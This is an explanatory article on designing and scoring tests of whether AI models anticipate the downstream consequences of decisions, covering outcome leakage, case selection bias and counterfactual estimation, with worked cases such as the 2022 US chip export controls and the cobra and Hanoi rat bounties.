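# Testing AI anticipation of downstream consequences against historical cases with known outcomes

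## What the test measures

A foresight test measures how well an AI model anticipates the consequences of a decision. The tester takes a past decision, such as a law, a product launch or a company's choice of supplier, tells the model what people knew at the time, and has it predict what followed. The tester then scores the prediction against the recorded effects. The models are mostly large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to continue a passage or answer a question. Most of the published evidence dates from 2025 and 2026, and much of it is in preprints. A good part comes from related work on forecasting and finance, which applies to foresight tests only by analogy.

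### One case from start to finish

On 7 October 2022, the US government barred exports to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them, and barred US persons from providing support. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) uses these controls as the running example for a benchmark (a standard set of test cases) on government policy. The same case can show how a foresight test works.

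The tester starts with a case record, which holds the text of one decision, its date, what people knew then, and the effects that later sources document. Here the decision date is 7 October 2022, and no information from after that day may reach the model. The tester gives the model the text of the controls and the situation at the time: who sold chips to whom, which firms made the tools, and what earlier restrictions had done. The model returns either an open-ended list of predicted effects or answers to questions that the tester fixed in advance, such as whether China would restrict its own exports in reply.

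The tester then compares the answers with the part of the case record that the model never saw. In Le and colleagues' account of the aftermath, chipmakers lobbied for different thresholds, foundries (factories that make chips to other firms' designs) and allied countries re-planned their supply, and China responded with its own controls. A model earns credit for predicting the Chinese controls, but not for expecting allied toolmakers to carry on as before.

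All of these are downstream effects, meaning changes that a decision causes, whether or not anyone intended them. The halt in shipments is a direct effect. The lobbying, the re-planning and the Chinese controls are second-order effects, because they are responses by people and institutions to the direct one. Second-order effects are usually harder to predict, since they depend on choices that other people have yet to make. A decision causes a change only if the change would not have happened without the decision. This is hard to establish, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the United States had left its export rules alone.

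The dates matter as much as the effects, because a model may recall an outcome from its training data instead of predicting it. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date up to which its developer says the training data runs. A model with a 2025 cutoff was very likely trained on accounts of the aftermath of the 2022 controls. Outcome leakage occurs when information about what happened reaches the model before it answers, whether through training data, a search result or a carelessly worded question. Le and colleagues withhold a measure's later events from the input, but they point out that this does not affect what the model already learned in training.

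A retrospective test uses cases whose outcomes the tester already knows, and all such tests are at risk of leakage to some degree. In a prospective test, the tester records the predictions before the outcome exists, so the outcome cannot leak, but the tester has to wait to evaluate them. Le and colleagues are keeping 68 predictions about pending measures, which they plan to evaluate after the current US Congress adjourns on 3 January 2027.

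### Events and consequences

Those 68 predictions concern whether a measure will pass, which is easier to score than what it will do. The official record shows whether a legislature adopted a bill. But a single law has many consequences for different people, spread over years, and no office keeps a list of them. Some will be disputed even afterwards, because prices that rise after a tariff, for example, might have risen anyway.

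Forecasting an event also takes different knowledge from forecasting its consequences. A forecaster can predict fairly well whether a bill will pass by knowing who controls the chamber and how rarely bills of that type pass, without reading the bill. Predicting what the bill would change requires knowing what its provisions do, who depends on the things they affect, and how those people are likely to react. A model's record at forecasting events is therefore only indirect evidence of foresight in the sense meant here. It provides some evidence of the model's judgement and handling of probabilities, but little about whether the model can trace an effect through to the people affected. Le and colleagues make much the same complaint about forecasts that stop at whether a bill will pass, because an analyst still does not know which parties the bill affects or whether it helps or harms them.

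### Why people fail to foresee effects

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the classic account in his 1936 article *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. He considered only purposive action, in which a person has a motive and chooses between alternatives, and he warned that "unanticipated" does not mean "undesirable", since some surprises are welcome. He listed five sources of unanticipated consequences: ignorance, error, what he called the "imperious immediacy of interest", basic values, and self-defeating predictions. A forecaster could do much more about some of these than others.

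Merton used "ignorance" to cover several situations. The same act may lead to different results on different occasions, so experience shows only a range of possible results. There may be too many forces at work for anyone to calculate the result. Or the knowledge may exist, but finding it would take more time and energy than the person can spare. A widely read forecaster can help most where the knowledge exists and the decision-maker lacks it. For example, irrigation schemes can spread schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasites that live in freshwater snails. An engineer planning canals may not know this, even though a physician in the same district does. Where the outcome depends on chance, more reading does not help, and the best available forecast is a probability.

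Merton's category of error includes mistakes in judging the present situation, inferring what will follow from it, choosing what to do and carrying it out. He singled out the habit of assuming that what worked before will work again, which leads people to overlook changed circumstances. A careful forecaster can avoid this mistake, but a language model may not start with an advantage. It has learned from accounts of past decisions, and it may predict the usual result of decisions that look similar.

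The immediacy of interest is a failure of attention in which someone wants the immediate result so badly that they never consider what else will follow. An outsider with no stake in the result can correct for this quite easily. A model working for a client is less of an outsider, because the client usually frames the request in terms of what they want.

Basic values are a harder case, because a person who feels bound to act in a certain way does not consider further consequences at all. Merton's example was the Protestant ethic of work and thrift, which produced wealth that later undermined the ascetic life. A devout merchant might well have carried on even if a forecaster had described that consequence to him, in which case better forecasting would have made no difference.

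A self-defeating prediction makes itself less likely to come true. Merton thought that Marx's forecast of growing misery among workers had encouraged them to organise, which slowed the development Marx predicted. A forecaster can try to allow for such reactions, but must guess how people will read the forecast. Retrospective tests remove this source of error because nobody involved in the historical case heard the model's prediction. For the same reason, a good score on historical cases is weak evidence of how well the model forecasts when people will read and act on its predictions.

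### Outcomes or plausibility as the standard

Scoring predicted effects against outcomes is laborious. Having a reader judge whether they sound reasonable takes much less work. *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Pei, Zhen and colleagues, 2025), a preprint drafted largely by an AI system, is an example of the second method. It profiles eighteen models with 21 prompts, two of which require a chain of effects. One prompt describes a valley where volcanic ash halves the sunlight. The other describes a government that suddenly puts a 50% tariff on all imported microchips, and the model has to trace the effects over two years.

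A second language model, Claude Opus 4.1, marked the answers by a rubric worth three points:

- one point for correctly identifying the immediate effect (manufacturers pay more for chips);
- one point for at least one plausible effect that follows from it (electronics become dearer);
- one point for at least one plausible third-order or systemic effect (consumers change their behaviour, or trade disputes break out).

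In the rubric, "second-order" means the next link in a chain, such as fewer rabbits in the volcano case. This is looser than defining it as an effect that arises from people's responses.

The large models scored high on these prompts, often perfectly, and Pei and colleagues conclude that causal reasoning is converging among the leading systems. The scoring gives reason to doubt that. The tariff has no country or year, so there is no outcome to check. One plausible effect is enough to earn the point, and a wrong prediction beside it loses no marks. The prompt also mentions consumer prices, the response of other countries and employment, so a model can collect most of the marks by writing a sensible sentence about each. If one model predicts a rise in technology jobs at home and another predicts a fall, both can get full marks for a plausible story. A record of a real tariff would offer at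 least some evidence of which was right. One of the eighteen models, Claude Opus 4.1, also marked its own answers. Pei and colleagues could still produce the profile of model behavior they wanted, but the scores are very weak evidence of foresight.

Plausibility has been a common standard in neighbouring work too. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reviewed 35 studies that simulate social life with interacting language-model agents. Fifteen relied solely on subjective assessments, and 22 used them as their main check. Le and colleagues, citing the review, say that the fifteen rested on "plausibility alone". This is a slight simplification, because Larooij and Törnberg mostly treat loose comparison with well-known social patterns as subjective too. One person coded the studies, the search dates from March 2025, and the studies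 simulate behaviour in general rather than predict the effects of particular decisions. The review is still relevant here because it found that when researchers compared simulated text with human text by objective measures, the two were often much less alike than believability tests had suggested. Larooij and Törnberg are especially wary of having a language model judge the plausibility of its own output, because the judge may share the errors of the system it is judging.

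A weaker standard has legitimate uses. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, wanted to compare policies against harms from AI in the media, set about five years in the future. For political manipulation alone there were 31 possible measures, which made more than two billion combinations, and none had outcomes yet. They had language models rewrite short scenarios as if a set of policies were in force, then rate the severity, magnitude and plausibility of the harm in a way that matched lay people's ratings. They say this captures "perceived harm mitigation, not actual harm mitigation", and offer it as a way to choose what to study further. They discarded a set of policies if the plausibility rating fell below 3 on a five-point scale, which happened less than 0.1% of the time. Language models almost always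 write plausible scenarios, so a plausibility threshold barely distinguishes between them.

Judging predictions by plausibility has a further flaw when the consequences were unanticipated. The people making the decision did not expect these effects, and some would have sounded far-fetched at the time, so a judge will tend to reward the conventional expectation and mark down a model that correctly predicted something else. Scoring against outcomes avoids this bias, but it can penalise a sensible warning about a danger that happened not to materialise. A single case therefore proves little about a forecaster, and a tester needs many cases, and preferably stated probabilities, before luck starts to even out.

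### Foreseeing a harm and giving it weight

Accuracy about consequences matters most when a system acts for more than one party or affects people who never asked it for anything. An AI agent that negotiates for a company affects the company's staff, its suppliers and the towns where they work, but its instructions may mention none of them. The text of a decision can also leave out those it affects. The 2022 export controls, for example, affected firms, foundries and foreign governments that the rule never names. A system that considers only the parties it deals with directly will miss harms to others, even if it is designed to avoid harm.

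A system may foresee exactly who will lose and still go ahead, or may use the forecast to shift the harm onto whoever is least able to object. In his lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, Max Weber contrasted an ethic of conviction, under which a person does what is right and leaves the results to God, with an ethic of responsibility, under which a person must answer for the foreseeable results of their actions. Two people who held these different views could agree on every forecast and still act differently, but a foresight test would give them the same score.

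The method of Barnett and colleagues shows the two abilities side by side in one formula. They rank a set of policies by

F = αM − βC + γD,

where M is the expected reduction in harm, C is the cost as experts assess it, and D is the support of lay people for the measures. M is a forecast, and so, in good part, is C. In principle one could check both against what happened after a comparable policy took effect. The weights α, β and γ express how much each consideration should count. When Barnett and colleagues set the three weights equal, their search picked only a few cheap and popular measures. When they gave priority to reducing harm, it picked many more, and of more kinds. A case record can show that an estimate of M was wrong, but it has no bearing on what α ought to have been.

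## Choosing the historical cases

Famous failures, such as the bounty on cobras that led people to breed them or the new Coca-Cola recipe that drinkers rejected, are a poor sample of decisions in general. A tester will probably think of them first, and they are easy to collect. But people remember them because they went wrong, because the story is short and has a moral, and because writers keep repeating it. Decisions that worked as intended or changed very little rarely become anecdotes. The 40-case policy benchmark in *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) accepted only famous cases, and 21 of them have counter-intuitive findings.

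The choice of cases can depend on which ones have been retold. In 2003 the historian Michael Vann published an article about a bounty on rats in colonial Hanoi. In an interview with Franceschini, in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, Vann recalled assuming that a few dozen colleagues had read it. In 2012 the producers of the popular economics show Freakonomics phoned him because the bounty illustrated "perverse incentives", a concept he had never come across. After that he found economists and business journalists citing the article. A tester collecting well-known cases would probably have missed the rat bounty in 2011 and included it a few years later, although the evidence about Hanoi had not changed.

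### How the mix of cases changes the score

Suppose a model flags 80% of the decisions that backfire and clears 60% of those that do not. A tester gives it 100 famous cases, of which 90 backfired. The model flags 72 of the 90 and clears 6 of the other 10, so it is right in 78 cases. Of its 76 warnings, 72 (95%) are correct.

Now suppose the same model, with the same ability as in the previous test, judges 100 decisions of which only 10 backfired. It flags 8 of the 10 and clears 54 of the other 90, so it is right 62 times. But 36 of its 44 warnings are false alarms (predicted effects that did not occur), so only 18% of its warnings are correct.

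| | 90 of 100 backfired | 10 of 100 backfired |
|---|---|---|
| Model: correct answers | 78% | 62% |
| Model: warnings that are right | 95% | 18% |
| Always answering "backfires" | 90% | 10% |
| Always answering "works as intended" | 10% | 90% |

In each column, a rule that ignores the case gets more answers right than the model. The 78% looks good only if the tester leaves out the 90%. The 95% is more dangerous, because a company might rely on it to start using the model on everyday decisions, where more than four in five warnings would be wrong if the 10% figure is about right.

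Balanced accuracy is less sensitive to the mix. It averages the model's success rate on decisions that backfired with its success rate on the others, which gives 70% in both columns and 50% for either fixed rule. The model therefore distinguishes the two kinds of decision better than a fixed rule does. But a user can't judge from balanced accuracy how far to trust a particular warning, because that depends on the base rate, meaning how often comparable decisions backfire. The 10% base rate here is illustrative, and the real one surely differs between decisions about taxes and decisions about soft drinks.

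### Checking the stock stories

The arithmetic above assumes that the tester knows which decisions backfired. For some of the best-known anecdotes this is doubtful.

In the usual version of the cobra story, the British administration in Delhi paid for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect the money, and when officials cancelled the scheme the breeders released their snakes, leaving more than before. The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019) found "little historical evidence" for it. Friends of Snakes Society, an Indian snake-rescue organisation, made a more detailed check in *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*. It went through newspapers and government records of the period and found no documentation of cobra breeding and no record of a prosecution.

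It did find real bounties, and a rumour that people bred cobras to collect them. In 1872 the government of Madras offered two annas for each venomous snake. Within a year it had paid for more than 1.25 million, and in May 1873 it halved the rate and restricted it to cobras. That September a newspaper reported an allegation that some people were breeding cobras for the reward, but doubted it because there were so many wild snakes to catch. In 1877 the government of Bombay argued that higher rewards would encourage breeding, but cited no instance of it. In 1887 it asked the Bombay Natural History Society about the practice. The society's secretary replied that breeding was "highly improbable" and that, as far as he knew, cobras had never bred in confinement. He suspected that the rumour arose because people collected wild eggs and kept them until they hatched. Sir Joseph Fayrer, a senior medical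 official who strongly supported the rewards, wrote in 1891 that venomous snakes grew too slowly for breeding to be profitable.

Friends of Snakes Society campaigns for snake conservation and wants people to drop the term "cobra effect", so it is not a neutral party. Most of the records it cites concern Madras, Bombay and Bengal, so it could have missed a small scheme in Delhi. Even so, a tester needs positive evidence before entering an effect in a case record, and the retellings provide none. *Bounties, Grants, and Market-Making Entrepreneurship* (Lucas and Fuller, 2018) says the British paid for tails, while The Week says they paid for skins. *Delhi's British government paid for dead cobras to cut…*, in the newsletter Consequences, asserts that the snake population ended up above its original level, which nobody could know without a count before and after.

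If a tester uses the Delhi story anyway, a model that predicts breeding gets full marks for agreeing with what Bombay officials assumed in 1877. A model that considers how long cobras take to mature and how easy it is to catch wild ones may well conclude that few people would bother to breed them, and it would lose the mark for what is probably the better answer. The tester could not tell from the scores whether the model or the answer key was wrong.

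The Hanoi rat bounty has much better support. Vann found a file in the French colonial archives with about a hundred forms counting the rats killed in two districts between April and July 1902. The daily count rose from a few hundred to the thousands, often between 7,000 and 14,000, and peaked above 20,000 before falling to zero. The file did not explain the figures, and Vann told Franceschini that he spent two decades piecing together the rest from other collections. The city paid for tails, and after three months officials discovered that residents were farming rats, cutting off their tails and releasing them to breed. Smugglers were also bringing in rodents from all over Tonkin, the surrounding region. This evidence is enough to score a prediction that people would farm rats for the bounty, but not a prediction that Hanoi would end up with more rats, because tail counts don't measure the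 living population.

New Coke poses a different problem, because the facts are well known but people disagree about how to interpret them. According to Coca-Cola's *New Coke*, the company changed its recipe on 23 April 1985, after taste tests with nearly 200,000 consumers, and brought the old one back 79 days later. It is easy to mark a prediction that the old recipe would return within a year, but harder to mark one that the launch would damage the company. Coca-Cola's lead over its main competitor had been slipping for 15 years, and the company, which has an obvious interest in a favourable account, claims that the brand "soared to new heights" afterwards. The Henry Ford, an American museum, mentions later studies that credit the rise in sales that year to the quiet launch of Cherry Coke. *Time* notes that most people call the episode one of the greatest marketing blunders in history, while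 a few still call it a stroke of genius.

The popular explanation for the failure, that people disliked the taste, is also doubtful. Mother Jones' *New Coke Didn't Fail. It Was Murdered*, an opinionated defence of the drink, reports that sales rose at first in Miami and Detroit, and that the company's weekly surveys of 900 consumers were favourable. Executives had expected a small group of angry customers but failed to foresee how that group would influence everyone else. If this is right, a model that predicts a flop because people will dislike the taste has the right outcome for the wrong reason. A tester who marks only "flop" or "success" would give it the same score as a model that predicts good early reviews followed by a spreading protest, even though the second model anticipated much more of what happened.

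### Cases that leave little trace

Correcting the anecdotes would still leave the sample unbalanced, because many failures are never retold. Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, describe this survivorship bias in tests on companies. Testers often start from the firms that exist today, which leaves out those that went bankrupt, merged or left the stock exchange. Generating questions from the news makes the bias worse, because firms that fail or quietly exit get less coverage. The researchers reviewed 164 papers on language models in finance and found that only two discussed survivorship bias.

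The effect on a score is easy to calculate. If a share s of firms survived, and the model is right about a fraction A₁ of the survivors and A₀ of the rest, its true accuracy is

A = sA₁ + (1 − s)A₀.

A test on survivors measures only A₁. Suppose that three quarters of firms survived and the model is right about 80% of those but only 40% of the others. Its true accuracy is 70%, but the test gives 80%. These figures are invented because Kong and colleagues, who write about finance, argue that the inflation exists but do not measure it. Records of product launches probably omit some failures too. A product that a company quietly drops after a few months will be missing from both the current catalogue and the list of great marketing blunders.

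Published studies are also biased towards large effects. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared trials of nudges in academic journals with 126 trials by two American "nudge units", teams that run such experiments for government bodies. Nudges are small changes in how an organisation presents a choice, such as a reminder or a simpler letter. The average nudge raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and by 1.4 points in the units' trials. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges.

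The small samples matter because researchers tend to write up significant results. The median nudge in the journals had about 500 people in its treatment group, compared with about 10,000 for the units' nudges. In a small trial, only a large estimate reaches statistical significance, and some large estimates are due to chance. In the 2020 working paper, DellaVigna and Linos estimated that a trial without a significant result had about a one in ten chance of being written up and published.

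A tester who took case records from the journals would therefore mark a forecast of 8 points as right and a forecast of 1 point as wrong, although the second is closer to what governments can expect. People who know the literature also seem to overestimate the effects of nudges. When DellaVigna and Linos asked forecasters to predict the average effect in the units' trials, the median answer was 4 points. Practitioners who worked with nudges did much better, with a median of 1.95. A language model that learned about nudges from published papers may overestimate their effects too, although the study did not test one.

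Journals tend to overstate how well interventions work, and anecdotes overstate how often they go wrong. Combining the two sources would not cancel these errors, because the errors affect different decisions.

Timing can also make failures scarce. When a legislature adopts a measure, the outcome is known immediately, but a bill that stalls counts as failed only when the legislature adjourns, which may take two years. When Le and colleagues looked for measures from after a model's knowledge cutoff, they found only three that had already failed: a state bill that a governor vetoed and two international measures that their sponsors withdrew. With three cases, one different answer changes the success rate by 33 points, so they left this version of the test out of their main results.

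Good outcomes tend to take longer to confirm than bad ones, because a harm becomes visible when it happens, but no particular date proves that a harm will never come. A set of recent decisions will therefore contain too many quick, conspicuous failures and too few confirmed successes. The tester can avoid this by setting a fixed follow-up period, such as two years, and including only decisions at least that old. However, older cases are more likely to appear in a model's training data.

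### Drawing cases from a complete list

The best remedy is to settle the list of possible cases, which statisticians call a sampling frame, before anyone looks at the outcomes. The frame could be a registry of trials, every bill in a legislative session, or every product that an industry's companies launched in a given period. The tester draws decisions from it at random and compiles a case record for each, including the dull ones.

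The nudge units show that this can work. From 2015 to July 2019 they recorded every trial they ran, 165 in all, and 87% of these had never appeared in a working paper or academic publication. DellaVigna and Linos excluded 39 of the trials because of their design, such as the lack of a clear control group, and not because of their results. A tester can check any exclusion rule by asking whether it would remove the same cases if they had turned out differently. For companies, Kong and colleagues recommend listing all firms that existed at the evaluation date, including those that later disappeared.

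A complete list takes more work, because historians have never studied most of the decisions on it. Whoever compiles it may treat missing evidence as evidence that nothing happened. Le and colleagues face the same risk when they code how companies and agencies responded to a measure, and they keep "verified no public action" separate from "insufficient evidence". A foresight test needs the same distinction. Otherwise, it would count a correct prediction about an obscure decision as a false alarm if nobody had recorded the effect.

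The list also gives the base rate of enactment. Le and colleagues checked 82,967 bills across six US Congresses and found 558 that concerned AI, of which 14 became law. Someone who predicted that all 558 would fail would be right 97.5% of the time, provided no bill still pending in the current Congress becomes law.

This is why a tester should always report trivial baselines, which for a foresight test are "always backfires" and "works as intended". A rule that uses one obvious fact about each case is a tougher comparison. Le and colleagues' model predicted whether measures would pass with a balanced accuracy of 0.80 when given only the bill. A rule based only on jurisdiction reached 0.86, because some jurisdictions in the collection had mostly adopted measures and others mostly failed ones. When the model was also given earlier events leading up to each bill, it reached 0.89, only slightly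 better than the rule. Similarly, if every bounty in a set of historical cases backfired and every subsidy worked, a model could score perfectly by identifying which cases were bounties.

The tester can prevent this by matching each decision that failed with a similar one that turned out differently. The snake bounties in Madras and Bengal are a good pair. Madras offered two annas and received over a million snakes in a year. Bengal offered the same amount in 1874, but most of its divisions reported no cobras. A newspaper of the time blamed the season and the pay, which was about an ordinary day's wage for dangerous and uncertain work. In Howrah, people also had to deliver the cobras alive, on a journey of several hours. A model that expects every bounty to produce a large number of claims would get only one of the two cases right. New Coke could similarly be paired with Diet Coke, which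 the same company had launched three years earlier and still sells. Diet Coke was sold alongside the original, whereas New Coke replaced it. The Henry Ford reports that some people see the replacement as the real reason New Coke failed.

One weakness of matching is that the tester has to know the outcomes to form the pairs, and may choose partners that make the difference too obvious. It helps to write down what counts as similar and then pick at random from all the successes that qualify. Matching also sets the share of failures at half, whatever it is in the world, so the tester has to reweight the results. For the model in the worked example, the share of warnings that are right at a base rate b is

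0.8b / (0.8b + 0.4(1 − b)).

This gives 67% in the matched set, 18% if one decision in ten backfires, and 4% if one in fifty does.

Reweighting corrects the proportion of failures in the test, but it still assumes that those failures are about as hard to foresee as failures in general. That is unlikely if they were chosen because they make a neat story. Reweighting also makes the results depend heavily on whichever cases are scarce. In the set with 90 failures and 10 other decisions, reweighting to a 10% base rate gives those 10 decisions 90% of the total weight. If the model changed its answer on one of them, its estimated accuracy would move by nine percentage points.

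### When to oversample disasters

One could reasonably object that rare disasters matter more than ordinary decisions and should be overrepresented in the test. If one decision in a hundred ends in disaster, a random sample would need about 5,000 cases to include 50 disasters, and nobody is going to compile that many case records. Oversampling disasters is then the only practical way to measure how many a model would predict.

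Low precision may also be acceptable when failures are expensive. In the example where 10 of 100 decisions backfired, 82% of the model's warnings were wrong, but a company that reviewed all 44 flagged decisions would find one backfire for every 5.5 reviews. Reviewing the remaining 56 would find two more, or one for every 28 reviews. If a backfire costs 20 times as much as a review, and a review would prevent it, the company would save money by using the model and reviewing only the decisions it flagged.

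The argument holds if the tester takes the disasters from a complete list, such as all product recalls in a period, and reports the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately. It does not justify testing on a collection of famous blunders and reporting a single accuracy figure. The test also needs a fair number of ordinary decisions, since a model that always predicts disaster would score perfectly on a set made up only of disasters. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 40% to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take about 90 ordinary decisions.

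## Establishing what a decision caused

Not everything that follows a decision is caused by it. Suppose a city raises its parking charges and visits to the centre fall by 20% over the next six months. If a department store also closed in that time, and visits would have fallen by 10% anyway, the higher charges caused only half of the fall. A model that predicted the charges would reduce visits by about 10% would be right, but a tester who compared its answer with the full 20% would mark it wrong.

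The effect is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the decision. Shi, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *InterveneBench*, define the average effect of a policy as

τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0)],

where Y(1) is the outcome with the policy, Y(0) is the outcome without it, and E is the average over the cases. For any one city only one of the two outcomes ever occurs, so the tester has to estimate the other. Every way of doing this depends on assumptions that the data cannot fully confirm.

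### Estimating the counterfactual

A randomised trial needs the weakest assumptions. People are randomly assigned to get a new letter or a new price, for example, so the two groups differ only by luck, and the untreated group shows roughly what would have happened to the treated one without the change. The American nudge units ran trials of this kind. The method still assumes that treating one group doesn't affect the other. Its main limitation is that governments and companies rarely randomise large decisions.

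Difference-in-differences uses a comparison group that nobody randomised. The estimate is

(treated after − treated before) − (comparison after − comparison before).

Suppose visits fall from 100 to 80 in the city with the new charges, and from 100 to 90 in a neighbouring town. The estimated effect of the charges is −10. This assumes that visits to the two places would have followed parallel trends without the charges, and that the charges did not affect the town. If 5 of the town's 90 visits came from drivers avoiding the charges, the town would otherwise have fallen to 85. The true effect is then −5, half the estimate. Second-order effects often involve such displacement, so the most similar comparison group may also be the one the decision affects most.

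Synthetic control compares the affected economy with a weighted average of other economies. The researcher chooses weights that make the average track the affected economy before the event, and treats the gap that opens afterwards as the effect. *The Synthetic Control Method with Nonlinear Outcomes* (2023) applies this to Hong Kong's economy after the 2019 protests against an extradition bill. The original method gave Argentina 12% of the weight in the "synthetic Hong Kong", while a modified version shifted weight to the United States. Both choices are defensible, but they produced different counterfactuals for the same event. Both versions also rely on the assumption that the protests did not affect the other economies in the average.

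A Bayesian time-series model needs no comparison group. The researcher fits it to patterns in the outcome's own history, such as its trend and weekly cycle, and projects them forward to get a range of likely values. This assumes the old patterns would have continued, so the estimated effect also includes the effects of anything else that changed at the same time.

Evidence so far suggests that testers can't rely on a language model to choose between these methods. Shi and colleagues built their benchmark from 744 published policy studies and asked models to design a suitable study for each policy. The strongest model they tested, GPT-5.1, chose the right statistical model only 49.3% of the time, though newer models may do better.

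Some decisions allow none of these methods. A peace treaty happens once, affects everyone who might have served as a comparison, and usually coincides with many other changes. The effects of New Coke are nearly as difficult to isolate, because Coca-Cola replaced the old recipe across the country and launched Cherry Coke in the same year. In such cases the tester has to rely on documents, which show what each party did, when it started, and what reasons it gave. Documents can support a claim that a company acted because of a rule, but they rarely support a numerical estimate of the rule's effect.

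### Five rule changes on Weibo

Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *No Note Is an Island*, used a time-series counterfactual to label a small foresight test. Weibo, a Chinese social network, lets users write corrective notes on misleading posts and reviews the notes before displaying them. The test covers five changes to this system:

- On 7 November 2023, Weibo let more users write notes and allowed several notes on one post.
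- On 20 December 2023, it began giving writers feedback on approval and showed notes more widely.
- On 23 April 2024, it updated its published description of the rules.
- On 7 May 2025, it introduced payments of 5 to 50 yuan for eligible approved notes.
- On 14 October 2025, it added labelled replies from companies and let users reuse existing posts more freely.

For each change, the researchers tracked four daily outcomes: notes submitted, active contributors, notes displayed, and an index of likes, comments and reposts. They measured each outcome over days 1–14 and again over days 29–90, which makes 40 questions. They fitted a Bayesian regression to the data from before the change to project what activity would have been without it. They labelled an outcome "stable" if the observed average was within 20% of the projection, and "increase" or "decrease" otherwise. This gave 16 increases,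 13 stable outcomes and 11 decreases.

Four language models received the text of each change and up to 90 days of earlier activity, and predicted the labels. Twelve people who knew the system answered the same questions from the same material.

| | Accuracy, days 1–14 | Accuracy, days 29–90 | Accuracy, all 40 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 70.0% | 63.3% | 66.7% | 0.622 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.3% | 53.3% | 53.3% | 0.434 |
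| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 56.7% | 46.7% | 51.7% | 0.385 |
| Human forecasters (mean) | 51.2% | 48.7% | 50.0% | 0.439 |
| Qwen3.6 | 53.3% | 25.0% | 39.2% | 0.380 |

Macro-F1 gives the three labels equal weight, so a forecaster who never predicts a decrease scores badly on it.

Always answering "increase" would get 40% of the questions right, only four fewer than the human forecasters. GPT-6 Astra beat the humans by almost seven. But the 40 questions cover only five changes, so they are not independent. Seven of the eight labels for the first change are "increase", as are six of the eight for the payments. Picking the most common label for each change and using it for all of that change's questions would get 28 of the 40 right, slightly more than GPT-6 Astra. The model's lead could therefore come from a correct general impression of one or two changes.

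The labels have weaknesses too. Fan and colleagues set the 20% threshold after inspecting how it would divide the labels among the three classes. That is much less serious than adjusting it to the models' scores, but the label for any borderline outcome still depends on a choice made after seeing the data. For example, a rise of 18% counts as stable but would count as an increase if the threshold were 15%. The labels also don't account for how uncertain the projection is. A series that often swings by 40% gets the label "increase" for a rise of 25%, which could easily be noise.

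The first two changes also overlap. The second came on day 44 of the first, so 47 of the 62 days in the first change's later window reflect both. The projection for the second change relies on data the first had already affected.

The April 2024 change is the most revealing. Weibo only revised its description of the rules, and Fan and colleagues could not verify when anything took effect. Five of the change's eight labels are "decrease" and none is "increase", even though a revised description would probably have little effect. The clearer rules may have put people off, but it seems more likely that activity was falling for some other reason that the projection missed. A model that answered "stable" throughout would have been marked wrong on five of the eight, though that may well be the correct causal answer. Fan and colleagues describe the outcomes only as associated with the policies,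 not as caused by them.

They also used the models to help simulate daily activity. The average correlation with what actually happened was between −0.10 and 0.16, even though the researchers had calibrated each simulation on the first 10 or 30 days after the change. Predicting an effect's direction is evidently much easier than predicting its timing.

### A complete record: the chip controls of 2022

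The US export controls of 7 October 2022 require a mixture of trade statistics and documents. The decision itself is a rule published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. The rule and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) set out its main provisions:

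- Exporters need a licence to send China chips above a performance threshold, or computers that contain them, and officials will normally refuse.
- Exporters need a licence for items destined for Chinese supercomputers or for factories in China that make advanced chips. The thresholds are 16 or 14 nanometres and below for logic chips, 18 nanometres and below for DRAM memory, and 128 layers or more for NAND flash memory.
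- US persons need a licence to support the development or production of chips at such factories.
- The controls on foreign-made products cover more goods when the buyer is one of 28 listed Chinese organisations.
- A temporary licence lets some manufacturing in China continue if the goods are for use elsewhere.

The provisions took effect in stages on 7, 12 and 21 October. The stated aim was to limit China's access to advanced computing for military modernisation, weapons development and surveillance.

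The record should also include what people knew that day, much of which was already public. The South China Morning Post reported that in August Washington had barred Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, from selling its A100 and H100 to customers in China without a licence. Nvidia disclosed that the restrictions put about $400 million in quarterly sales at risk, according to Fortune (2023). In September, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called for "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips, a change of policy that CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* highlights. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) describes how China was already subsidising its chip industry through a national plan and the Made in China 2025 programme.

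Some consequences were visible in the decision itself. The Bureau created the temporary licence to limit disruption to supply chains, so a model that predicts disruption may only be repeating the text. The Bureau also mentioned consultations with allies and said it would adopt multilateral controls if a relevant international regime agreed on them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, warned that the controls would encourage China to build its own chips, but Fortune (2024) dates his warning to the previous May, seven months after the rule, so it does not belong in this part of the record.

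The tester has to grade how strongly the evidence ties each later event to this particular rule. China's complaint to the World Trade Organization on 12 December 2022 (dispute DS615) is an easy case, because it challenges the controls themselves and could not have existed without them. The fall in US chip exports is nearly as clear. Bonnet and colleagues compared monthly exports of controlled products to China with exports of unaffected products and destinations from January 2017 to August 2024, and found that US chip exports to China fell by 21%. This figure covers four waves of controls between 2020 and 2023, so the record should attribute the direction of the change to the October rule, but not the whole 21%.

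The Netherlands and Japan introduced their own controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023, in agreement with the US government. The link to the rule is fairly strong, because a ban on American equipment does little if Dutch and Japanese firms can sell similar machines. This gave Washington a reason to press for matching controls. Without the rule, it might still have pressed for them, but probably later.

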